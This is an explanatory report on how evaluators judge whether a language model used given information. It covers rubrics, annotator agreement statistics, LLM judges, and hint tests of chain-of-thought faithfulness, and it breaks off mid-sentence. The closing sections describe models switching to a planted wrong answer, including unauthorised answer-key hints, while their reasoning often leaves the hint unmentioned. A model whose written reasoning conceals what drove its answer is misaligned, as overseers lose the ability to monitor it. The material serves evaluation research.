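# Observable and subjective judgements of whether a model used the information it was given

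## What can it mean to say that a model used information it was given?

A language model is a program that writes text in response to an input, which usually contains more than the user's question. A search system may add passages from documents, and the assistant's memory may add a preference the user stated last month. Researchers sometimes include a hint at the answer to a test question to see what the model does with it, and a company may include a fact with an instruction not to reveal it to the customer. In this report, "given information" means any such item that an evaluator wants to trace.

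Evaluators trace whether a model used the information by labelling its replies. A person who does the labelling is called an annotator. Because human reading is slow, evaluators often prompt a second large language model (LLM) to do it instead, and that model is called an LLM judge. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 give a yes-or-no judgement on each of 10,276 pieces of model reasoning, at a cost of $48.99. Both annotators and LLM judges follow a rubric, which is the written rule plus the answer options. The shortest rubric would be "Did the reply use the information? Yes / No."

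That rubric is ambiguous because "use" can stand for several claims that need different evidence. When an annotator ticks "yes", readers cannot tell which of them is true.

### Five claims about one reply

Suppose an assistant's memory contains the note "The user is vegetarian." The user asks what to cook on a cold evening, and the assistant recommends lentil soup. Someone reading the exchange says that the assistant used the note. That could mean any of the following.

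| Claim | What it comes to in the soup case | What the labeller has to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | The reply contains the word "vegetarian" or an agreed equivalent | The reply |
| Support | The note contains what would justify a statement in the reply, such as "this fits your diet" | The reply and the note |
| Acknowledgement | The reply, or the reasoning that the model wrote out before it, presents the diet as a reason for the soup | The reply and the reasoning text |
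| Dependence | With a different note, or none, the assistant would have recommended something else, or the soup less often | Further outputs, from inputs that differ only in the note |
| Appropriateness | Letting the diet bear on the answer was the right thing to do | The reply, the situation and a standard of good conduct |

Mention is the easiest to check. "Try lentil soup" doesn't mention that the user is vegetarian, while "Since you're vegetarian, try lentil soup" does. "Try a hearty meat-free soup" counts as a mention only if the rubric lists "meat-free" as an equivalent, which somebody has to decide before the labelling starts. The decision is a bit arbitrary, but any careful reader can apply it once it is written down.

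Support is a relation between two texts, so it doesn't depend on what happened inside the model. But the labeller first has to work out which statement to check, and this may be difficult. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, study retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which retrieve documents and cite them in their answers. They point out that a citation is often attached to a fragment. In one of their examples it follows the single word "tallest", and the reader has to reconstruct the claim that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. "Try lentil soup" is harder to check because it states nothing, so the labeller has to turn it into something like "lentil soup suits a vegetarian". Even then the labeller needs the recipe as well as the note, because many people make lentil soup with ham.

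To check for acknowledgement, an evaluator can often read the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they answer, as well as the reply. The reasoning might contain "vegetarian, so not the stew" while the reply is only "Try lentil soup", in which case the model acknowledges the diet without mentioning it in the reply. A model can also mention information without presenting it as a reason. "I remember that you're vegetarian! Lentil soup is cheap and takes half an hour" mentions the diet, but the reasons it gives are price and time. Young describes this pattern in exam questions with a planted hint, where the model's reasoning records that a professor suggested answer B, then works through the chemistry and also arrives at B. A word search will find the hint, but an evaluator has to read the text to judge whether it presents the professor's opinion as a reason.

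An output depends on a piece of information if changing that information would have changed the output. In "Since you're vegetarian, try lentil soup", the opening clause almost certainly depends on the note, since the model would otherwise have had little reason to write it. The choice of dish may not, because lentil soup is a common answer to a question about cold evenings and the assistant may well have recommended it anyway. The labeller therefore has to specify which part of the output the claim is about.

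One more output doesn't settle much either, because the same model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Suppose the assistant recommends lentil soup in 30 of 100 runs with the note and in 29 of 100 runs without it. Then the note made no detectable difference to how often it recommends the soup. If the counts are 30 and 4, the note made a large difference. The note can also stop the assistant from recommending something. If beef stew appears in some of the replies without the note but in none of the hundred with it, no single reply would show this.

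Judging whether a model used information appropriately requires an outside standard. Few people would object to an assistant that considers a vegetarian's diet when suggesting dinner. If the user had asked what to cook for a visiting father who loves beef, suggesting the same vegetarian soup because of the user's diet would look like a mistake. If the user had asked about train times, a friendly remark about vegetarian food would strike some readers as attentive and others as creepy. And when the assistant has instructions to withhold a fact it was given, leaving it out is usually right.

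Wallat and colleagues also distinguish appropriateness from support, but they use "appropriateness" more narrowly, to mean whether a citation is relevant and meaningful. In their example, someone asks how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has citations on the words "novel" and "the choice" but none on "three months", which is what the person wanted to know. Even if the documents support the cited words, the citations are almost useless to the reader.

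A reply can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. "I know you're vegetarian. How about beef stew?" mentions the user's diet but is plainly bad advice. "Try lentil soup" can depend heavily on the note without mentioning diet.

Research papers use the word "faithfulness" for at least three of the five claims, which makes the claims harder to sort. Wallat and colleagues report that earlier work on cited answers used "answer faithfulness" to mean support. They reserve "citation faithfulness" for a citation whose document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it, so their term also requires dependence. Young counts a model's reasoning as faithful if it acknowledges a planted hint as a factor in the answer, and concludes that the word covers "a family of related constructs". "Because you're vegetarian, try lentil soup" is faithful if the term means acknowledgement, but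 not if it requires dependence and the model would have suggested the soup anyway. A percentage of "faithful" replies is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without knowing which claim the labellers were checking, and naming the claim is safer.

### How much inference a label needs

The labels also differ in how much interpretation they require. An observable property is a feature of an output that independent readers with the same written rule can check against the text with little inference. A subjective judgement is a label that depends on the reader's interpretation, standards or guesses about what lies behind the text. These are two ends of a scale, with "the reply contains the word 'vegetarian'" at the observable end and "the reply respects the user's way of life" near the subjective end. "The reply gives the diet as a reason" falls somewhere between them. This last label is easy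 to apply when the text contains the word "because", and harder when the diet appears in one sentence and the soup in the next.

People who studied newspapers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Their method, content analysis, sorts and counts what communications contain. *Content analysis*, a teaching page from Pompeu Fabra University, gives the classic definition from Bernard Berelson's *Content Analysis in Communication Research* (1952): the "objective, systematic and quantitative description of the manifest content of communication". Manifest content is what is on the page. The definition excludes latent content, which is what a reader takes the page to convey beneath its surface. Counting the articles that contain the word "strike" is manifest coding, while deciding whether the newspaper sides with the strikers is latent coding.

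Berelson's contemporaries made the same distinction using the words "objective" and "subjective". According to *Content Analysis Introduction*, Leites and de Sola Pool contrasted the method's objectivity with "impressionistic" ways of talking about symbols. Janis and Fadner held that impressions are enough for broad classification and for spotting gross changes over time, but that counting becomes necessary when the hypotheses are precise. That seems about right for model replies too. An evaluator who reads fifty replies and comes away feeling that the assistant forgets people's diets knows what to examine more closely, but doesn't have a number to compare with next month's result.

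Researchers who observe lessons have a second version of the distinction, based on how much the observer has to infer rather than on layers of the text. *A Review of Classroom Observation Techniques in Postsecondary Settings* (Hora and Ferrare, 2013) traces it to Harry Murray, who developed an inventory of teaching behaviours in the 1980s. Murray (1997) separated low-inference categories, such as whether the instructor uses technology, from high-inference ones, such as the quality of the teaching or how far the students' minds are engaged. He preferred low-inference categories because they make data collection more reliable and feasible, and because teachers may find it easier to use the results to change their teaching.

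Classroom observation tools differ in how much observers have to interpret. *Identifying Effective Teachers* (2022), from RISE, a research programme on school systems, describes four such tools. With two of them, observers sat in the classroom and filled in a checklist of ready-made categories, which required little interpretation. With the other two, observers watched video clips of around 20 minutes and made qualitative judgements, so RISE classes those tools as high-inference. Filmer, Molina and Wane (2020) compared data from several classroom tools and found that agreement between raters can be low, especially for some of the subjective ratings.

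A good rubric can use both kinds of judgement. The research institute SRI hosts an observation guide with two forms. On the first, observers log what happens without judging it. If a teacher asks a confusing question, for example, they write down the question without calling it confusing. On the second, they give their professional judgement of the lesson and support it with evidence from the log. In the soup example, a grader would first copy out the sentence that mentions the diet, then say whether the reply took the diet seriously. A second reader who disagrees with the verdict can then at least see the evidence for it.

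How far along the scale a given rubric sits is something one can try to measure. Strong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Should Teacher Observation Systems be Used for Making High-Stakes Decisions?*, define inference as drawing conclusions or making assumptions from incomplete or indirect evidence, and they reject the habit of sorting rubrics into two boxes. They go through a rubric, count the judgements that require inference, and divide by the number of indicators (the separate things the rubric tells observers to score):

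$$\text{inference load} = \frac{\text{number of inferential judgements}}{\text{number of indicators}}$$

They count five kinds of judgement. A made-up rubric item, "The reply effectively takes the user's diet into account, 1 to 5", needs all of them:

- The labeller decides whether a given sentence is an example of the thing at all. Is "hearty" about diet?
- If the rubric lists sub-behaviours, such as leaving out meat or offering a substitute, the labeller decides which of them are present.
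- The qualifier "effectively" needs a meaning.
- "Takes into account" refers to something unseen, which the labeller has to infer. In a classroom rubric the equivalent is a phrase like "teacher anticipates possible misunderstandings".
- The labeller picks a point on the scale.

If the item is changed to "The reply contains 'vegetarian', 'meat-free' or 'no meat'", only the first kind is left, and it is nearly trivial, though it does not disappear entirely. Strong and colleagues assign loads of 3.6 and 3.1 to two rubrics widely used in Texas, and their own rubric, with which raters only count behaviours, still has a load of 1.0.

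It is uncertain whether a lower inference load gives better data. In the experiment, scores from the counting rubric correlated at 0.29 with how much pupils learned in the lesson, while scores from the other two rubrics correlated at about zero. But there were only 30 lessons, none of the correlations was statistically significant, and the counting rubric also had its own methods of calibration and scoring. The result is consistent with the idea that inference makes the data worse, but it cannot show that inference caused the difference.

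Hora and Ferrare caution, about the low end of the scale, that writing criteria down does not by itself make a label observable. The UTeach Observation Protocol's developers argued that observers' opinions would play no role in its data because every item refers to a stated criterion. One of those items is that the classroom environment "encourages students to generate ideas", and observers rate its frequency and quality in a global judgement at the end of the class. It is hard to see how they could do so without relying on opinion. Hora and Ferrare also caution that even purely descriptive protocols contain prior judgements, since somebody chose which behaviours to record. An evaluator who counts mentions of the diet has already decided that mentions are worth counting, and the count may be perfectly reproducible but of no use to the team.

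### Two reasons a label can be hard

The inference-load formula gives every judgement the same weight, as Strong and colleagues acknowledge. For labels about use, this hides an important difference between appropriateness and dependence. Both are hard to label from a reply and would score as high-inference, but they are hard to label for different reasons.

Readers apply different standards when they judge whether a reply is appropriate, and more evidence about the reply will not remove the disagreement this causes. Two annotators who have the whole conversation, the note, the reasoning and a thousand further outputs may still disagree about whether an assistant should bring up someone's diet unasked. Similarly, in classroom research, raters' existing beliefs about good teaching are a major reason why scores on evaluative protocols vary so much, according to work that Hora and Ferrare review.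 If a team writes its own standard into the rubric, such as "bring up the diet only when the user asks about food", annotators will probably agree on whether a reply met it, but this does not settle whether the standard is a good one.

A model's output does not show whether the model depended on a piece of information. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that contains exactly that answer. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or the answer may have come from its training, with the citation added afterwards because the document happened to match. The output is identical in both cases. Reading the reasoning text does not settle the question either. Young concedes that all three automatic methods in that comparison, because they work on visible text, can establish whether the text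 acknowledges a hint but not whether the model relied on it.

There is still a fact of the matter in both the Berlin and soup examples. The assistant either recommends lentil soup more often with the note in its input than without it, or it does not. The annotator lacks the evidence to tell, but it is obtainable. Classroom researchers in this situation collect more data. One protocol that Hora and Ferrare describe comes with an interview after the lesson, partly to validate what the observer recorded. Interviews work poorly for a language model, because asking the assistant why it chose the soup only produces another text, which is at best another acknowledgement. But an evaluator can run the same occasion again with one line of the input changed, which no classroom researcher can do.

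An evaluator has to make several choices before measuring dependence. In the soup example, someone has to choose whether to delete the note or replace it with "The user eats meat", whether lentil curry is the same recommendation, and how big a difference in frequency counts as dependence. Different choices can give different answers. Wallat and colleagues admit that their causal definition is somewhat abstract, and they doubt that any single test could be sufficient. But these choices define the question, and two evaluators who make the same ones and run enough outputs should get nearly the same count. Judging appropriateness still requires opinion, whatever choices the evaluators have agreed on.

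Whether a model's reply depended on the information is therefore a question of fact. A label that someone assigns after reading one reply is still a subjective judgement, because the reader has to guess what lies behind the text. Teams that confuse factual questions with subjective ones tend to choose the wrong remedy. If they treat dependence as a matter of opinion, they are likely to hire more annotators and take a majority vote, which gives them a more consistent guess. They may also treat appropriateness as a missing fact and look for a correct answer that more data cannot supply.

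Annotators can also agree because they share a guess. Suppose two of them both assume that any meatless dish came from the note and that any dish with meat did not. They will agree on nearly every reply, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two labellers after correcting for chance, will be close to 1. Kappa would be just as high if the assistant recommended meatless dishes equally often to people who eat meat, so it doesn't show whether the note affected the replies.

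## What does agreement between annotators show?

When two annotators apply the same rubric to the same replies, how much they agree is evidence about how much the label depends on the reader. Labels for an observable property should agree closely, almost by definition. It is harder to infer from agreement that a property is observable, because annotators can agree by sharing a guess, as they did about meatless dishes. The amount of agreement also depends on how it is measured.

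### Three ways to count

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, read 100 replies and answer yes or no to the question "Does the reply give the user's diet as a reason for the recommendation?" Percentage agreement is the share of replies on which their answers match. If both say yes to $a$ replies and both say no to $d$ of the $N$ replies, then

$$P_o = \frac{a+d}{N}$$

The trouble is that people who don't read the replies will also agree some of the time. If Ana and Ben each toss a coin, their answers will match on about 50 replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by estimating how often the answers would match by chance, given how often each annotator says yes. With $p_A$ for Ana's share of yes answers and $p_B$ for Ben's,

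$$P_e = p_A\,p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B), \qquad \kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Kappa is the agreement the annotators reached beyond chance, divided by the most they could have reached beyond chance. It is 1 when all their answers match, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Krippendorff's alpha divides how much the labels on the same reply differ by how much they would differ if all the labels were shuffled among the replies, then subtracts the result from 1. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that on a five-point scale of appropriateness, a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. For two annotators and a yes-or-no label, alpha is usually close to kappa.

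### Why 90% agreement can give a kappa of 0.80 or −0.05

Suppose Ana and Ben label two batches of 100 replies. In the mixed batch, half the users asked about dinner and half about trains. In the dinner batch, everyone asked about dinner, and the assistant nearly always brought up the diet.

| | Mixed batch | Dinner batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 90 |
| Both say no | 45 | 0 |
| Only Ana says yes | 5 | 5 |
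| Only Ben says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the mixed batch, each annotator says yes 50 times, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.80. In the dinner batch, each says yes 95 times, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. This is higher than their actual agreement of 0.9, so kappa is negative, at (0.9 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05.

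Ana and Ben may have been just as careful with the dinner batch. If each annotator independently mislabels 5% of replies, they will agree on 90.5% of them whatever the batch contains. But kappa will be about 0.81 if half of the replies truly deserve a yes, 0.61 if nine in ten do, and 0 if all of them do. Statisticians call this drop in kappa without a drop in agreement the kappa paradox. In the simulations in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it starts to appear once one label covers more than 60% of the cases.

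However, the low kappa reflects a real disagreement about which replies deserve a no. In the dinner batch, Ana and Ben each said no five times, but never about the same reply, so their labels don't help the team find the occasional reply that ignores the diet. The counts are consistent with all 100 replies deserving a yes and the ten noes being slips, but also with some replies deserving a no and the annotators being unable to recognise them. This matters for labels about given information because the event of interest is often rare, such as an assistant revealing a fact it was instructed to withhold.

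The simplest remedy is to publish the four counts, which take up one line. One can also calculate agreement separately for each answer. For "yes", this is twice the number of items both annotators marked "yes", divided by the total number of "yes" answers they gave. The calculation for "no" is the same. In the mixed batch, both figures are 90%. In the dinner batch, agreement is 95% on "yes" and zero on "no", which describes the batch better than any single coefficient. For labels with many categories, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* similarly recommends checking how much each category contributes to kappa.

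Another option is Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* reports that AC1 stays close to the percentage agreement when all the joint labels fall in one cell, as they do in the dinner batch. AC1 is about 0.89 there and 0.80 in the mixed batch, so it ranks the two batches in the opposite order from kappa. It also does not reveal the failure on "no". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against interpreting AC1 on the verbal scale for kappa, where 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial".

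Evaluations of AI systems sometimes report more than one measure of agreement. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) used LLM judges to rate software agents on 40 capabilities, and for several of these a single rating dominated. The paper therefore reports alpha alongside a coefficient that resists the effect of this imbalance, as well as agreement on the decisions that determine an agent's final level. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI models, reports both percentage agreement (86.7%) and kappa (0.71) between its LLM judge and six annotators. These figures imply chance agreement of about 54%, so the labels cannot have been very lopsided and the kappa is fairly easy to interpret.

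### Agreement about the wrong thing

Two people who mark which replies contain the word "vegetarian" will have a kappa of 1 unless one of them makes a mistake. They have measured mention about as well as anyone can, but their kappa doesn't prove that the result is a good measure of the share of replies that "used the note".

Poor agreement between annotators limits how well a label can measure the intended claim. In classical test theory, if a panel's average rating has reliability $R$, its correlation with anything else can be at most $\sqrt{R}$. Good agreement raises this limit, but the label's actual correlation with the intended claim may still fall far below it.

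Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found an example of this in existing data. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 news summaries, with the same instructions, for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Each panel was internally consistent. For coherence, the reliability of the average rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, and on all four qualities a single crowdworker's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with those of the other four. Yet the experts' average ratings correlated with the crowdworkers' at only 0.01 to 0.07. Measuring reliability within either panel alone would not have revealed this disagreement.

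The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the news article behind the summary but hardly at all with which of 16 systems had written it, while the experts' ratings did separate the systems. An LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers', so its "agreement with humans" depended on which panel it was compared with. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause of the difference between the panels. The experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores in the second, so the procedure differed as well as the people, and nothing in the data shows that either panel was right. Still, these figures make it hard to treat agreement within a panel as evidence that the panel rated what the rubric named.

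### Why annotators disagree

Low agreement is also easy to misread. It does show that a label, with this rubric and these annotators, isn't working as an observable property. It doesn't show that the question is a matter of opinion. At least four things can make Ana and Ben disagree:

| Source | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Ben skips the last sentence, which gives the diet as a reason | A second, careful reading |
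| Ambiguous item | The reply recommends a soup that "should suit you", perhaps because of the diet and perhaps because of the cold | More context, if there is any |
| Ambiguous rule | The rubric doesn't specify whether "a good meat-free choice" counts as giving a reason | A clearer rubric |
| Differing standards | Ana likes an assistant that brings up a stored diet unasked, and Ben finds it intrusive | Nothing, unless the team adopts one standard |

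Only differing standards between annotators make the label subjective in a way that better instructions and more care can't fix. An ambiguous rule is the team's fault, and it can make automatic labellers disagree as well as people. That possibility applies to Young's three methods for detecting an acknowledged hint.

Researchers in natural language processing long treated differences between annotators' labels as noise and took a majority vote. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argued against this and proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences, which arise because the item is ambiguous, the annotator is uncertain, people really disagree, or several answers are correct. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all hold, but still counts slips of attention as errors. On Plank's account, a majority vote makes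 sense for a question like "Does this image contain a bird?" but often not for one like "Is this comment toxic?"

A label alone doesn't show whether it was a slip or a considered judgement, so researchers have to collect more information. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) collected annotators' reasons. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first made the second true, made it false, or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if the people who had given it rejected all of their own explanations for it.

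In one pair, the first sentence stated that newspapers might charge only 5 or 6 cents for each preprint, and the second that the price can reach $5. Two annotators answered "neither" because the text gives no maximum, and all four later accepted their explanations. One annotator answered "true" with the explanation "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", which all four later rejected, including the annotator who wrote it. Another answered "false" because the text mentions cents and not dollars, but rejected this explanation on second reading, although two colleagues accepted it. A majority vote would have given the right label here, but it would not have shown that the other two answers were mistakes rather than minority views.

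Across the dataset, alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the labels that annotators had rejected in their own work. It rose to 0.69 when they kept only the labels whose explanations most of the other annotators accepted. The last figure calls for caution because removing labels that other annotators reject is bound to raise agreement, and may remove minority views along with mistakes. The starting alpha was also low by design, because the researchers drew the sentence pairs from a set that earlier annotators had disagreed about. Still, the annotators later judged a good part of the apparent disagreement to be their own error. Some disagreement remained after those errors were removed, with sentence pairs keeping an average of 1.5 labels.

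Another approach is to collect the same label from the same person more than once. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, model the error that annotator $i$ makes on item $j$ on occasion $t$ as a sum:

$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the item, which affects every annotator. The term $\rho_i$ covers the annotator's stable tendencies, such as strictness or lack of expertise, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ covers passing slips caused by tiredness or distraction. For questions without a single right answer, the model also includes $\delta_{ij}$, the difference between this annotator's considered reading of the item and the shared one. If Ben labels a reply "no" in March and "yes" in April, that points to a slip. If he labels it "no" both times and Ana labels it "yes" both times, they probably differ in something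 more stable.

Chew and colleagues applied the model to the VariErr data and found that the main source of error depended on what they treated as the truth. When the consensus label was the truth, items varied more than annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 in the model). When each annotator's own later judgement was the truth, annotators varied far more than items (1.19 and 0.05). Chew and colleagues conclude that stable personal differences describe this task better than a single shared truth. I'm cautious about that conclusion because it rests on four annotators and one task. Chew and colleagues also point out that two people may agree consistently because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

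The model has no separate term for a vague rule. If the rubric leaves a gap and each annotator fills it consistently in their own way, the resulting disagreement looks like a difference in standards, and repeating the labelling won't distinguish the two. The team has to rewrite the rule and see whether the disagreement goes away.

The share of disagreement that comes from error probably varies a lot between tasks. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared or rated model replies. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure error. Disagreement also occurs on questions that aren't subjective. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes that labels differ across a wide range of applications, both between annotators and when one person labels the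 same item again. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places labelling tasks on a spectrum of subjectivity. It recommends fixing the disagreement that comes from mistakes or unclear guidelines and recording the disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience.

### Five annotators per turn

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) shows these problems in conversations with a model. It introduced UPHELD, a large collection of dialogues by professional script writers. The researchers withheld the writer's next turn and had various models write one instead. Five annotators rated how closely the model's turn matched the writer's in content and in style, and whether it was a reasonable continuation. None of these labels is about given information, but comparing the content of two texts is similar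 to checking whether given information supports a response.

The average kappa was 0.33, and all five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the items. That fraction is less bad than it sounds, because unanimous agreement becomes less likely with each added annotator. Even if every item had a clear answer, five annotators who were each right 76% of the time and made errors independently would all agree on only about a quarter of the items. The rate of unanimous agreement alone therefore can't show whether the annotators were careless or the questions were subjective.

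Subasic and colleagues then grouped the items by how many of the five annotators had chosen the most common label, and compared that label with an LLM judge's yes-or-no verdict. The judge scored 0.755 where two annotators had agreed, 0.80 where three or four had, and 0.93 where all five had. Subasic and colleagues describe the score as agreement with the most common label but give no formula. Five yes-or-no answers always produce a majority, so the human labels must have had more than two levels, and it is unclear how the judge's verdicts were matched to them. The scores are best read as some kind of match rate, and certainly not as kappas. The correlations they report separately for the content label also rise with annotator agreement, from 0.53 to 0.59 to 0.83.

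Subasic and colleagues take this to mean that human disagreement measures how difficult an item is. That is plausible, but part of the rise may have other causes. They deliberately included some easy items, in which the "model's" turn was a random sentence or a paraphrase of the writer's own, and human agreement was highest on those. The label with the most votes is also less reliable when only two people chose it, so a judge's score would fall on such items even if the judge were no worse at them.

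The label for reasonableness has the same problem as the dinner batch. Annotators found nearly everything reasonable except the random sentences, and the yes-or-no judge's correlation with their labels was only 0.13. Subasic and colleagues treated the label mainly as a sanity check.

### Scoring a judge where people disagree

Measuring accuracy requires a right answer, and on contested items the panel's majority label usually stands in for one. Suppose 55% of all suitable annotators would label a certain reply "appropriate". A panel of five drawn from them will return that label about 59% of the time. A judge that always gave the more common opinion would therefore score about 59% on replies like this one, and no improvement to the judge could reliably raise that score.

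There may also be no single right answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that an annotator who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable still has to pick one if the form allows only one. People and models may settle such cases differently, and the difference then looks like an error by the model judge. In an experiment with five commercial models that rated the toxicity of text, the usual validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one Guerdan and colleagues selected after allowing for several defensible answers.

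Comparing how well the judge agrees with people to how well people agree with each other can also mislead. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a re-analysis of human ratings of software. In one dataset, three people had rated how adequately summaries described a piece of code. On the summaries where all three ratings differed, alpha among the raters was about zero, while GPT-4-turbo's alpha with their median rating was 0.41 to 0.45, so the model seemed to match the human consensus better than the raters matched each other.

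He and colleagues then tested a human as the judge. They set one rater aside to play that role and called a summary contested if the remaining two disagreed. The human judge beat the other two raters by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, compared with GPT-4-turbo's margins of 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. The advantage comes from how the contested summaries were selected. Raters whose disagreement makes a summary contested are bound to agree poorly on the contested group, so any judge who had no part in the selection will score better by comparison.

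Comparing a model with pooled ratings gives it another advantage, because a median smooths out individual slips. On contested commit messages (the notes programmers attach to a change), GPT-4's alpha with the median of six ratings was 0.63, against 0.40 among the raters themselves. But when He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other five, the human figure rose to 0.57, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models' alpha with human labels was also higher, by 0.08 on average, when the reference was a majority vote instead of individual annotators. With He and colleagues' fairer comparison, the best model judges from the original software studies fell below the human baseline overall in all three datasets they examined, and newer models did not consistently do better.

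When human agreement is low enough, comparing a model with human annotators no longer tests the model. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which describes a procedure for deciding whether an LLM can replace an annotator, warns that even an uninformative model can pass if people barely agree. It recommends using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

A judge's kappa with a human can match the kappa between two humans even when the judge doesn't make the same distinctions as people. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines what models do when a user disputes their answer, and one of its labels sorts what happens to the original claim into four outcomes. The judge's kappa with a human annotator was 0.52, and the kappa between two humans was 0.54. But when both humans chose the same outcome for a reply, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four outcomes into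 two, keeping the claim or dropping it, raised this to 85.2%. On most of the study's other labels, the judge matched the humans' shared answer 84% to 96% of the time.

A panel's opinion may be the only standard for appropriateness, so an evaluator can at best report whose opinion it was and how divided the panel was. But an evaluator can test dependence by running the assistant with and without the note, then score annotators and LLM judges against the results, which may show that even a unanimous panel was wrong.

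## Why do judges disagree about whether a model's reasoning relied on a hint?

An annotator who reads a single reply has to guess whether the given information changed it. In a hint test, the evaluator removes some of this guesswork by first checking experimentally whether a hint changed the model's answer. A judge then reads the model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought") and labels whether it acknowledges the hint. Judges often label the same reasoning differently, in large part because they are answering different questions about it.

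### How the hint test works

One of the questions that Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, use as an example is about archaeology:

1. The evaluator asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The model answers A, Mississippian, which is correct.
2. The evaluator asks again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The model now answers B, Hohokam.
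3. The evaluator keeps this case because the answer moved to the hinted option. If the model had stayed with A, the evaluator would have dropped it.
4. A judge reads the reasoning from the second run and labels whether it acknowledges the hint.

In one response, the model acknowledges the professor's hint by writing that Mississippian seems to fit best, but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it writes that the Hohokam were known for their temple mounds and maize, and answers B without mentioning the professor.

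The third step provides evidence of dependence, but two runs can't show that the hint caused any particular change of answer, because models also change their answers by chance. Chua and Evans found that this happened about 1% to 5% of the time, even with the sampling randomness set to zero. The rate can be much higher. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 difficult science questions without any hint. The model got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included a hint towards the right answer, the test would have attributed all 16 changes to the hint. A hint towards a wrong answer reduces this problem, since a model that is usually right rarely picks one particular wrong option by chance.

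The third step also discards most of the data. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer in 67% to 76% of cases despite a misleading hint. Many of the models did not mention the hint in those cases either.

### Three acknowledgement rates for the same cases

The 10,276 pieces of reasoning in Young's comparison come from a companion study, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints towards the same wrong answer. The comparison excludes one hint, which only reordered the options. The other five were text, and they changed the model's answer to the hinted option 10,276 times.

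Young then labelled every case with three classifiers:

- A keyword search looked for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested". It found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases.
- A pipeline ran the same search, then passed any reasoning without a match to three LLM judges, which voted. Its rate was 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4 read every case and found an acknowledgement in 69.7%.

The keyword figure needs some caution. Young also gives keyword rates for each kind of hint, and these average about 82% when weighted by the number of cases, not 74.4%. The figures for the other two classifiers do add up, and the disagreement between them varies greatly with the hint:

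| Hint | What it tells the model | Cases | Pipeline | Sonnet | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | An expert professor believes the answer is B | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | The model chose B in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | Tags around the question contain an answer key with B | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects B | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
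| Unethical | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed B | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

For the sycophancy hint, both classifiers found an acknowledgement in 1,095 cases and neither did in 54. The pipeline alone found one in 883 cases, and Sonnet alone in 2. The pipeline therefore said yes 97.2% of the time and Sonnet 53.9%, which gives

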